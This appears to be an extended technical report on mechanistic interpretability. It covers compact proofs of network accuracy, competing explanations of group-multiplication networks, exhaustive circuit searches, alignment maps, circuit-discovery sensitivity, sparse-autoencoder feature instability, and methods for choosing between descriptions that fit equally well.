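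The evidence that accuracy matters is also correlational. Among proofs that treat attention as a single column-times-row product, guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention tables were closer to such a product. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding give weaker guarantees. These proofs also compress the network more, and stronger compression usually loses more detail. A fair comparison of two descriptions therefore has to hold the amount of computation roughly constant.

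Short proofs can reveal something about a network. For example, replacing the direct path's scores with their average over all possible last numbers hardly changed the guarantee, so the last number has little influence along that path. But Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they say, because they don't understand how the network copies.

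### Groups, with three cards

The disagreement mentioned at the start of this report concerned networks trained on group multiplication, a mathematical operation. It is the clearest case of researchers using compact proofs to choose between rival descriptions.

A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone. The six ways to rearrange three cards form a group: leaving them alone, three swaps of two cards, and two rotations that move all three. Combining any two gives one of the six, and the order matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but the reverse order gives CAB. The networks receive two rearrangements and have to output the combined one. Most of the experiments used five cards, which have 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs.

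A representation assigns a matrix to each action so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the actions. If the three cards are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2-by-2 matrix describes it. A simpler representation assigns −1 to each swap and 1 to the other three rearrangements. Both representations are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller ones.

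A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the two rearrangements that leave the third card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed action gives a coset. In this example, each coset consists of the two rearrangements that send the third card to a particular place.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues re-examined both earlier explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations. On their account, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of the entries of one irreducible representation. The network converts the two inputs into matrices and multiplies them with the help of its ReLU units. To compare the product with each possible answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes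 that answer and adds up the diagonal entries. For the triangle, this sum is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for every other answer.

Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman proposed in 2024 that the networks use cosets. In their account, a hidden unit's input weights are the same for all members of a coset, and the unit is close to zero whenever the right answer belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise the unit is active and favours all the answers outside that coset. In a simplified version with three cards, each unit covers one card and one place. If the right answer is to leave the cards alone, the active units are those that match a card with a new place, such as "card 1 goes to place 2", and each counts against the rearrangements that make that move. Two units count against a swap because it moves two cards, three count against a rotation, and none count against the right answer.

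Wu and colleagues found that every network they examined had both properties that the earlier teams had observed in individual units, so the observations were compatible even though the two algorithms were not. Neither account specified how the units work together. The representation account left the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers, and left out the constants that the network adds to its output scores.

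Their own account starts from a set of vectors that the representation only rearranges, such as the three corners of the triangle. They call this a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the representation. The network has a hidden unit for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and all these units share a single direction, a. For inputs x and y, the score of a possible answer z is

score = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′), summed over all pairs b, b′

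Three cards need nine units. If the corners have length one and the vector a has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with them, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5. The lead of 1.5 is the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, because changing the inputs only changes which answer gets which score. This symmetry makes a short proof possible, since a program can check an ideal network of this form by running it once.

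The account also solved an earlier puzzle. The five-card group has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, and networks learn one much more often than the other, which dimension alone can't explain. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common one and 10 for the rare one, so the common one needs at least 25 units and the rare one at least 100. Across the different representations, networks more often learn those with a smaller minimum ρ-set.

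### Testing the accounts on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card group and wrote one program based on cosets and another based on ρ-sets. Each program builds an ideal network that follows its account exactly. It then calculates the least lead the right answer could have in the ideal network's scores, and the furthest the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. The program counts the real network as right on an input only if the lead is more than twice this distance.

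Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and certified an average accuracy of 50.4%. About half the networks had guarantees close to 100%, and most of the others had 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks. The coset program certified 0% for every network, and Wu and colleagues report no useful guarantee from the representation account either.

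The researchers inspected the networks on which the ρ-set program had failed and found two kinds of departure from their account. In some networks, the direction a varied from unit to unit. These networks performed worse and had larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs b, b′ had no unit. The 55 networks with neither departure had an average guarantee of 91.7%. This accounts for practically all of the overall average, so the other 45 had guarantees of about zero. Because the researchers identified the departures by studying failures, the 91.7% figure isn't an independent test of their account.

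The account fits some other groups less well. One or both faults appeared in 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four cards, and in 78% of those trained on the 60 five-card rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), researchers have seldom compared different networks' representations systematically. Running the same program on many networks can reveal differences between them, because a description that fits one network may fail on another.

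The 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the description. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search several times and kept the version with the best guarantee. They guaranteed only accuracy and got no meaningful limit on the networks' loss, which takes confidence into account.

### What the guarantees settle

The results favour the ρ-set account where its guarantees are high. A false description could not have produced them, although a partly right one could in principle. The coset program's 0% is weaker evidence, because a program can fail when its author makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge they may have done. Turning a description in words into a program also involves judgement, and Wu and colleagues, who proposed the ρ-set account, wrote both programs. A supporter of the coset account might write a better program for it.

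Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on the networks' internals, such as exchanging the weights for the two inputs, reversing signs and replacing ReLU with the absolute value. The results could have counted against the account, but they were little evidence for it, because Wu and colleagues found similar effects in networks that can't use the coset algorithm. They repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, which rules out the coset algorithm. Every intervention had an effect in the same direction as before. Exchanging the weights reduced accuracy to about 4%, compared with 1% in the original experiment, and using the absolute value lowered the loss in both cases.

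Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the approach takes many explanatory virtues into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the ρ-set study.

Later theory explains part of the structure that these researchers all found. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training leads each hidden unit to a single irreducible representation (along with its complex conjugate) from almost any random starting point. The matrices that describe the unit's input and output weights also become column-times-row products, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had measured very similar patterns in their networks. But the proof covers networks that square their units' inputs instead of applying ReLU and that see every pair of inputs during training.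 For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, it also describes units individually, while the dispute was about how they combine.

### Why guarantees loosen as networks grow

The main objection to compact proofs is that they have to allow for the worst combination of every small effect that a description leaves out. In a network with many layers, the limit on the error can grow by the rule

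error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty. The real errors may largely cancel, but the program can't assume so without a reason that it can check.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately to save computation, the bound on the error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

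More possible inputs are less of a problem than more layers. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. However, these networks had only one attention head.

Gross and colleagues also reply that they offer compact proofs as a measure of understanding, not as a way to scale interpretability. On this view, a weak guarantee reveals a gap in the description. This was often true of the group networks, where failed guarantees led Wu and colleagues to faults they hadn't known about, but it wasn't true of the attention example. There, the researchers knew that the matrices combined harmlessly because they could multiply them and check, but they had no way to prove it with less computation. A weak guarantee can therefore result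 from a missing description, a carelessly written program or the lack of any short proof, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone.

Another reply is to stop requiring worst-case guarantees. Gross and colleagues suggest guarantees based on how errors typically combine, which is the approach behind ARC's surprise accounting. These guarantees would not be certain, but a description whose small errors cancel could get credit for that.

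A better description can sometimes reduce the problem without giving up certainty. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yip and others on networks that do modular addition. Yip and others found that the ReLU units together approximate an integral, and they used this to bound the network's error in linear time.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. These tools can also certify that a circuit still matches the network when the activations substituted for components outside the circuit vary within a range. Both guarantees concern only the match between circuit and network, so they don't depend on whether the network gives correct answers.

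So far, researchers have had to write a new program for compact proofs about each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary in which each feature helps to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time, using the rule given above. At each hidden unit of an MLP layer, it keeps only the feature with the largest contribution and counts the effects of all the others as error.

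In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplies only about 30% of the total size of the contributions to a hidden unit, so the researchers added a training penalty on the others. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. They also tested keeping only the largest feature for each hidden unit in one layer. With a moderate penalty, the model retained 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder preserved, compared with 10% without the penalty.

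The resulting guarantees are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, a 33-million-weight network that writes simple stories. The researchers have an explicit formula for the error only in MLP layers, and they describe their method as a proof "in principle". For a whole language model, even a small one, compact proofs can't yet distinguish between two descriptions, because both would have a guarantee of zero.

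## How often several descriptions fit equally well

Two descriptions can also tie because both fit perfectly. To find out how common perfect ties are, researchers have to list and test every candidate, which is possible only in tiny networks. In larger networks, they can change a method's settings or random seed and see whether it returns the same description.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

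In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through networks that compute logic gates. Their main example, like network A, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, giving 18 connections and at most 2^18 = 262,144 sets of connections to test.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran each subgraph as if it were a complete network and kept the ones that made no errors. They tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate on the units feeding into it, by looking for a cut-off that divides the unit's activations into 0s and 1s. An interpretation assigns a gate to every unit in the circuit. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for units that could carry its intermediate values.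 They accepted a mapping between formula and units only if every interchange intervention, which swaps internal states between inputs, had the effect the formula predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect mappings, although the researchers tried only two formulas.

### What counts as a different explanation

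Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, so it can produce ties that matter little, as in network A.

On A's four inputs, the first hidden unit has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the second has 0, 0, 0 and 1. The second unit is therefore an AND gate. The first is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and another AND gate if it is 1.5. Two AND gates can't produce the right output, because they don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0), so the first unit must be an OR. The output gate could then be either "OR but not AND" or "the OR and the AND differ". These disagree only when the OR is 0 and the AND is 1, which never happens in an ordinary run.

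An investigator can make it happen with an intervention, by running A on (0, 0) and inserting the second unit's value from (1, 1). The output is then 0 − 2 = −2, which is on the same side of the cut-off as 0, so the output gate is "OR but not AND". The circuit-first search doesn't include this step, so it would count both interpretations.

Many of the published interpretations differ only on combinations of 0s and 1s that never occur. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and these use only six ways of dividing the activations into 0s and 1s. The four interpretations that share each division differ only on such combinations.

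The algorithm-first search is stricter, because swapping states does create such combinations. In the same network, 4 of the 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 mappings in total. But all four formulas compute "OR but not AND". Two of them differ only in that the 0s and 1s of their intermediate values are exchanged. The other two differ from each other in the same way, and both redundantly repeat the check that at least one input is 1. If these differences are ignored, the search found one algorithm in several places. The place matters for some uses, such as editing the network, which requires knowing which units to change.

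The circuit count is also inflated because it includes every perfect circuit, even one that is just a smaller perfect circuit plus a connection that never affects the answer.

Other choices make the counts too low. The search for interpretations assigns each gate to a single unit, so it misses gates that are spread over several. In the later experiments, the researchers tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's parts, because there were too many others to test. The totals are therefore poor estimates of how many truly different explanations exist, but they show that far more than one explanation meets the stated criteria.

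### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different sizes. The table gives the median number of accepted explanations, excluding networks where a search found none.

| Search | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Some of the growth occurs because larger networks have more possible sets of connections. Going from two to five units per layer raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, which multiplies the number of possible sets by about a billion.

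When the researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer on one to six gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected networks learning more gates to use their units more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity for alternative explanations. It is therefore risky to extrapolate the growth in explanations with network size to language models, which have far more units but also learn far more tasks.

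Better training didn't remove the ties. With noisy training inputs, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had more interpretations, so the average total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Noise had no significant effect on the algorithm-first counts. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of accepted algorithms only modestly. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

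To try data more realistic and complex than in the logic experiments, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last layers, which have three units each and 21 connections in total, because the rest was too large to search. They found 3,209 valid circuits in this part. Any one of these, combined with all of the rest of the network, reproduces the network's answers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

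### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm-first search assigned each intermediate value to particular units. Researchers can instead convert a layer's activations into new coordinates before a swap. This conversion, called an alignment map, has to be one-to-one so that they can undo it afterwards. Most researchers allow only rotations or similar linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

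1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts and all digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
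5. The network gives the right output for every input.

To see why the proof works, suppose there are four inputs and a layer with two units. By the second condition, the inputs produce four different pairs of activations. The map can convert the pair for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), the pair for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

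If the first coordinate stands for one of those variables, a swap runs the network on input 1 with the first coordinate taken from input 3. The result is (3, 1), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it back to almost anything. The 3 identifies the input that supplied the variable and the 1 identifies the input that supplied everything else, which is enough to determine the algorithm's output. By the third condition, some activations make the network produce that output, so the map can convert (3, 1) to those activations. If the map treats all 12 mixed pairs this way, every swap succeeds.

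The map in this example is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It gives no evidence of how the network computes, because the same construction works for another algorithm with a different table. The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn. When there are infinitely many inputs, the proof relies on the fact that the real numbers, unlike the inputs, can't be listed one after another, so there are always enough unused activations.

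Network A doesn't meet the second condition, because its hidden state is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network B's algorithm treats these two inputs differently, so no map can align that algorithm perfectly with A. But larger networks seldom lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the condition if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. They also observed no violations in the small networks they trained.

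### Maps that training can find

The proof shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the units as they are, a linear map equivalent to a rotation, and a non-linear map built from a reversible neural network.

Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithms they had chosen. Given three pairs of vectors, P, Q and R, the task was to decide whether the vectors match in Q and in at least one of the other pairs. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "P or R", then checks whether Q is true as well. The researchers trained two networks, each to encode the intermediate values of a different algorithm in its second hidden layer. The table gives the approximate interchange accuracy of maps they trained afterwards.

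| Algorithm built into the network | Correct algorithm, linear map | Rival algorithm, linear map | Rival algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| OR, then AND | 100% | 65% | 100% |

With linear maps, the test identified the algorithm that the researchers had built in, but it could no longer tell the two algorithms apart when the maps were non-linear.

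They found similar results in Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one in which John buys flowers for Mary. Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights, although these models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's progress more closely and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

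Because of this pattern, the researchers lean towards thinking that the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't formally justify the inference. The proof fails if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it. A more flexible map could find it, but could also appear to find a variable that the network doesn't store.

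Even a flexible map can fail in practice. One candidate algorithm for a task that compares four vectors starts by copying the first vector. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small, because further tests suggested that the network does retain the first vector. Low scores, like high ones, can therefore reflect the map's size.

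### Is this only overfitting?

Sutter and colleagues accept that the map in their proof, which has a separate entry for every swap, merely memorises the answers, and they call this a form of extreme overfitting. Building that map requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map trained on limited data will work on new inputs. But they say the maps they trained did work on new inputs, including sentences that weren't in the training set.

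Those sentences could still contain names from the training set. In a stricter test on the largest Pythia model, the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing. They could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect accuracy and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on names shared between training and testing.

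Testing on new kinds of input can thus expose a map that relies on memory, but it may not show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with three pairs of vectors, the researchers tested the maps on newly generated vectors, and both algorithms still looked right with the non-linear maps. Nobody has yet shown how different the test inputs must be to tell such algorithms apart.

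### Changing the settings of a circuit search

An investigator can't list every circuit in a language model, so they run one discovery method with one set of settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined whether two competent analysts who make different but defensible choices would reach the same conclusion. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. The study is a single-author preprint on one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, the sentences about John and Mary. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

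The plan combined choices from published software: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the source of replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording, and the random seed. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 were usable.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. The statement gives the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. If n of the N usable combinations lead to a given statement, the share of pairs that disagree is

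flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all statements

The flip rate was 73.2%. If all nine statements had been equally common, it would have been about 88.9%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the combinations, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. The circuits themselves also differed, with the median pair sharing only 4% of the edges found in either circuit.

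The choice of metric affected the flip rate most. If all analysts used the same metric, the rate would fall to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice would leave it above 70%. The metric also affected whether a combination produced a circuit. Almost every combination produced one when the metric was comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit, but only 22% did when it was sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable combinations instead of the planned 25%, and a more even mixture could have had a different flip rate.

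### Disagreement at equal size

Some of the disagreement arises only because the circuits differ in size, from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the statements and kept only the layers, the flip rate was 57.3%. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it further, to 27.1%, which is the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located.

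The figure is also an average over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always received the same statement. When the statement included the size class, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed at each smaller size.

At equal sizes, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search finds something real about the network. Its advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits were more consistent. They also appeared more consistent over all sizes together, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP layer, so it always receives the same statement.

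Some of these circuits fit much worse than others. A third of the usable circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right on about half of the examples, compared with about 95% for the largest ones. An investigator could reject many of the small circuits for their poor fit. The 73.2% therefore measures how much a conclusion depends on the settings, while the exhaustive searches in tiny networks count descriptions that fit equally well because they make no errors.

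### When different circuits do the same thing

Disagreement about edges would matter less if the circuits were versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, as summarised by Mahale, varied the input statistics while keeping the task fixed, and found structurally different circuits that implement the same computation.

Mahale tested this explanation by comparing which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the examples. But two circuits will often agree by chance if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it was 0.015, so although the circuits succeeded about equally often, they did so on largely unrelated sets of examples.

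This is good evidence that the small circuits aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about the large ones, which agree on 92% of the examples. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% by chance, so kappa depends on a few mistakes, and circuits that share the main mechanism could still differ in those. The two papers could also both be right, because they varied different things. Changing the inputs may yield several versions of one mechanism, while changing the objective, ablation and threshold may yield circuits that work differently.

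A circuit also depends on which prompts are sampled. Mahale reports that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard have studied this kind of uncertainty by treating interpretability as statistical estimation and analysing the variance of its results. In Mahale's study, the random seed determines the prompts, and using the same seed throughout lowers the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%.

Disagreement drops only slightly when the seed is fixed, so agreeing on a sample of prompts wouldn't make analysts agree. The choice of prompts could still matter a lot. If every combination of settings led to a statement picked at random, fixing the seed wouldn't reduce disagreement among analysts whose other settings differ, but changing only the seed would still change most statements. To measure sampling error, a researcher has to repeat one analysis on new samples with everything else unchanged.

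### Features from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the random initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

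By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of the 160-million-weight Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. Among nine trained on the smaller model with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

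Earlier work suggested that the choice of seed mattered less. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds, and two runs can reach similar results without learning the same features. Other reports found that dictionaries trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used a different activation function, and in their own experiments both differences increased the overlap. Longer training also increased it, while allowing more features to be active at once reduced it.

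Training autoencoders from the same seed can also make their features more similar than they would otherwise be. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. Some of the similarity that other researchers found between features in neighbouring layers may therefore come from the common starting point.

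Features that appear in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. Automatic tests gave better scores on average to the labels of shared features, but some unshared features also had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder could have missed the feature for country names.

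However, comparing individual features can exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose the activations for some concept lie in a plane. One autoencoder might learn three directions in that plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other set, a similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries would share no features here.

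Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In artificial data with known structure, autoencoders trained from different random seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different features.

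This evidence suggests that different autoencoders recover the same subspaces more consistently than the same directions within them. Where single features fail to reappear, this favours descriptions based on blocks of several directions, like those that Fel and colleagues proposed. It doesn't establish that the network itself uses the recurring subspaces as units, because two autoencoders trained with the same objective may find the same subspaces due to that objective's biases.

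## What can justify a choice between descriptions that tie

Another test would break many ties, so an investigator should look for one before arguing about which candidate is better. A sensible first step is to check whether the candidates are the same description in different words, and then to search for an input or an intervention on which they disagree. If the tie remains, the investigator can restrict how descriptions may be matched to the network's internals, giving a reason for the restriction, and only then consider simplicity and purpose.

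Suppose a network controls a door. Its three inputs are 1 or 0 and record whether a visitor has a badge, a code and a matching fingerprint. We call it network D:

h1 = ReLU(badge + code − 1)
h2 = ReLU(badge + fingerprint − 1)
h3 = ReLU(badge + 2·code + 4·fingerprint)
y = h1 + h2

The door opens if y is above 0.5. The third unit has a different value for each of the eight possible visitors, but the output doesn't use it.

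Two investigators who have seen only the outputs propose different steps. In the OR-first description, the network checks for a code or a fingerprint, then for a badge. In the AND-first description, it checks for "badge and code" and for "badge and fingerprint", and opens the door if either check passes. Both descriptions give the right output for all eight visitors.

### The same description in other words

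In a third possible description, the door stays shut only if "badge and code" and "badge and fingerprint" are both false. This is the AND-first description reworded. It has the same intermediate values in the same places, so no swap of internal states could distinguish them. The OR-first description assigns different intermediate values to a visitor with only a code and a visitor with nothing, whereas the AND-first description assigns both visitors the same values.

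All three are equivalent, however, as summaries of the outputs alone. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a more abstract causal model whose outputs match a circuit's within a set error. By this definition, any circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself, and changing the level of detail produces more interpretations. Investigators therefore have to fix the level of detail before asking whether two descriptions are equivalent.

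An investigator can test whether one circuit's parts perform another's function. Large circuits need such a test because nobody can settle the question by reading them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested 75 circuits from five language models on the task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The researchers grouped the prompts by how common their words were and found different edges for different groups. But edges found for only one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

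In a separate experiment, the same tests did distinguish the circuits in small networks trained on a task with two rules that rely on different parts. This makes the negative result more convincing, although the tests could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

### A test on which they disagree

The two descriptions of network D agree for every visitor, but an intervention distinguishes them. For a visitor with only a code, h1 and h2 are both 0. The investigator replaces h1 with its value for a visitor with a badge and a code, which is 1, and the door opens, as the AND-first description predicts. If h1 stored "code or fingerprint", the swap would change nothing, because both visitors have a code. The same test with fingerprints shows that h2 doesn't store "code or fingerprint" either.

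*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that if some candidate answers every test question about the network exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. Removing questions can only enlarge that set, so an investigator can't break a tie between perfect candidates by asking fewer questions.

### Which mappings to allow

A supporter of the OR-first description could reply that the network spreads "code or fingerprint" over several units. Because of h3, every visitor produces a different hidden state. A flexible enough conversion into new coordinates can therefore make the OR-first description pass every swap, by the lookup-table construction from Sutter and colleagues' proof. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), where he argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence,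 if they change enough of their other beliefs. The supporter likewise keeps the algorithm by changing the mapping.

The OR-first description fails under every linear mapping. With such a mapping, each swap changes y by the difference between a number for one visitor and a number for the other, and no choice of these numbers gives the right output in every case.

The restriction to linear mappings needs a justification other than the result it produces. In network D, one reason for it is that the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units in which h3 has a weight of zero, while the flexible mapping works only because it uses h3. This reason is weaker in a deep network, where several later units together can extract information that no single weighted sum contains. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that a network stores the relevant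 information linearly can use linear mappings, while others may have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

Networks with random weights offer another check. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. To catch similar errors in interpretability, an investigator can score a method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculate

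p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to detect whether a film review was positive. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Sutter and colleagues' most complex mappings also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained network that compares vectors. When a family of mappings fits an algorithm to random networks this well, a high score on the trained network is poor evidence for the algorithm.

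### What remains to decide

An investigator who had turned to simplicity first would have got network D's mechanism wrong by choosing the OR-first description, which needs two logic gates, over the AND-first description, which needs three.

Once the swaps have shown which mechanism the network uses, the two descriptions can serve different purposes. The OR-first rule is shorter and always right about who can get in, so it can be used as a summary of behaviour. Someone who wants the door to stop accepting fingerprints needs the AND-first description, which shows that setting h2 to zero will do this without affecting codes.

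### Odds from a code

Some ties still remain, for instance because separating the candidates would take more inputs than can be run. One argument for choosing the shorter candidate is based on converting length into probability. In an ideal code, a description of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^−L, so a description that is 13 bits shorter than another starts with odds of 2^13, or about 8,000 to 1, in its favour.

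These odds come entirely from the code. A code that gave the rival a short string would reverse them, and the argument gives no reason to think that either code reflects what trained networks are like.

The odds are also less decisive than they look. Suppose a network has 8,192 possible inputs and a short rule fits every input tested so far. For each input there is a rival description, "the short rule, except on this input". Naming the input takes 13 bits, so if we ignore the bits needed to say "except", the odds against each rival are 8,192 to 1. But the 8,192 rivals together have as much prior probability as the short rule. Before any tests, someone who trusted this code should give only even odds that the rule has no exceptions rather than exactly one.

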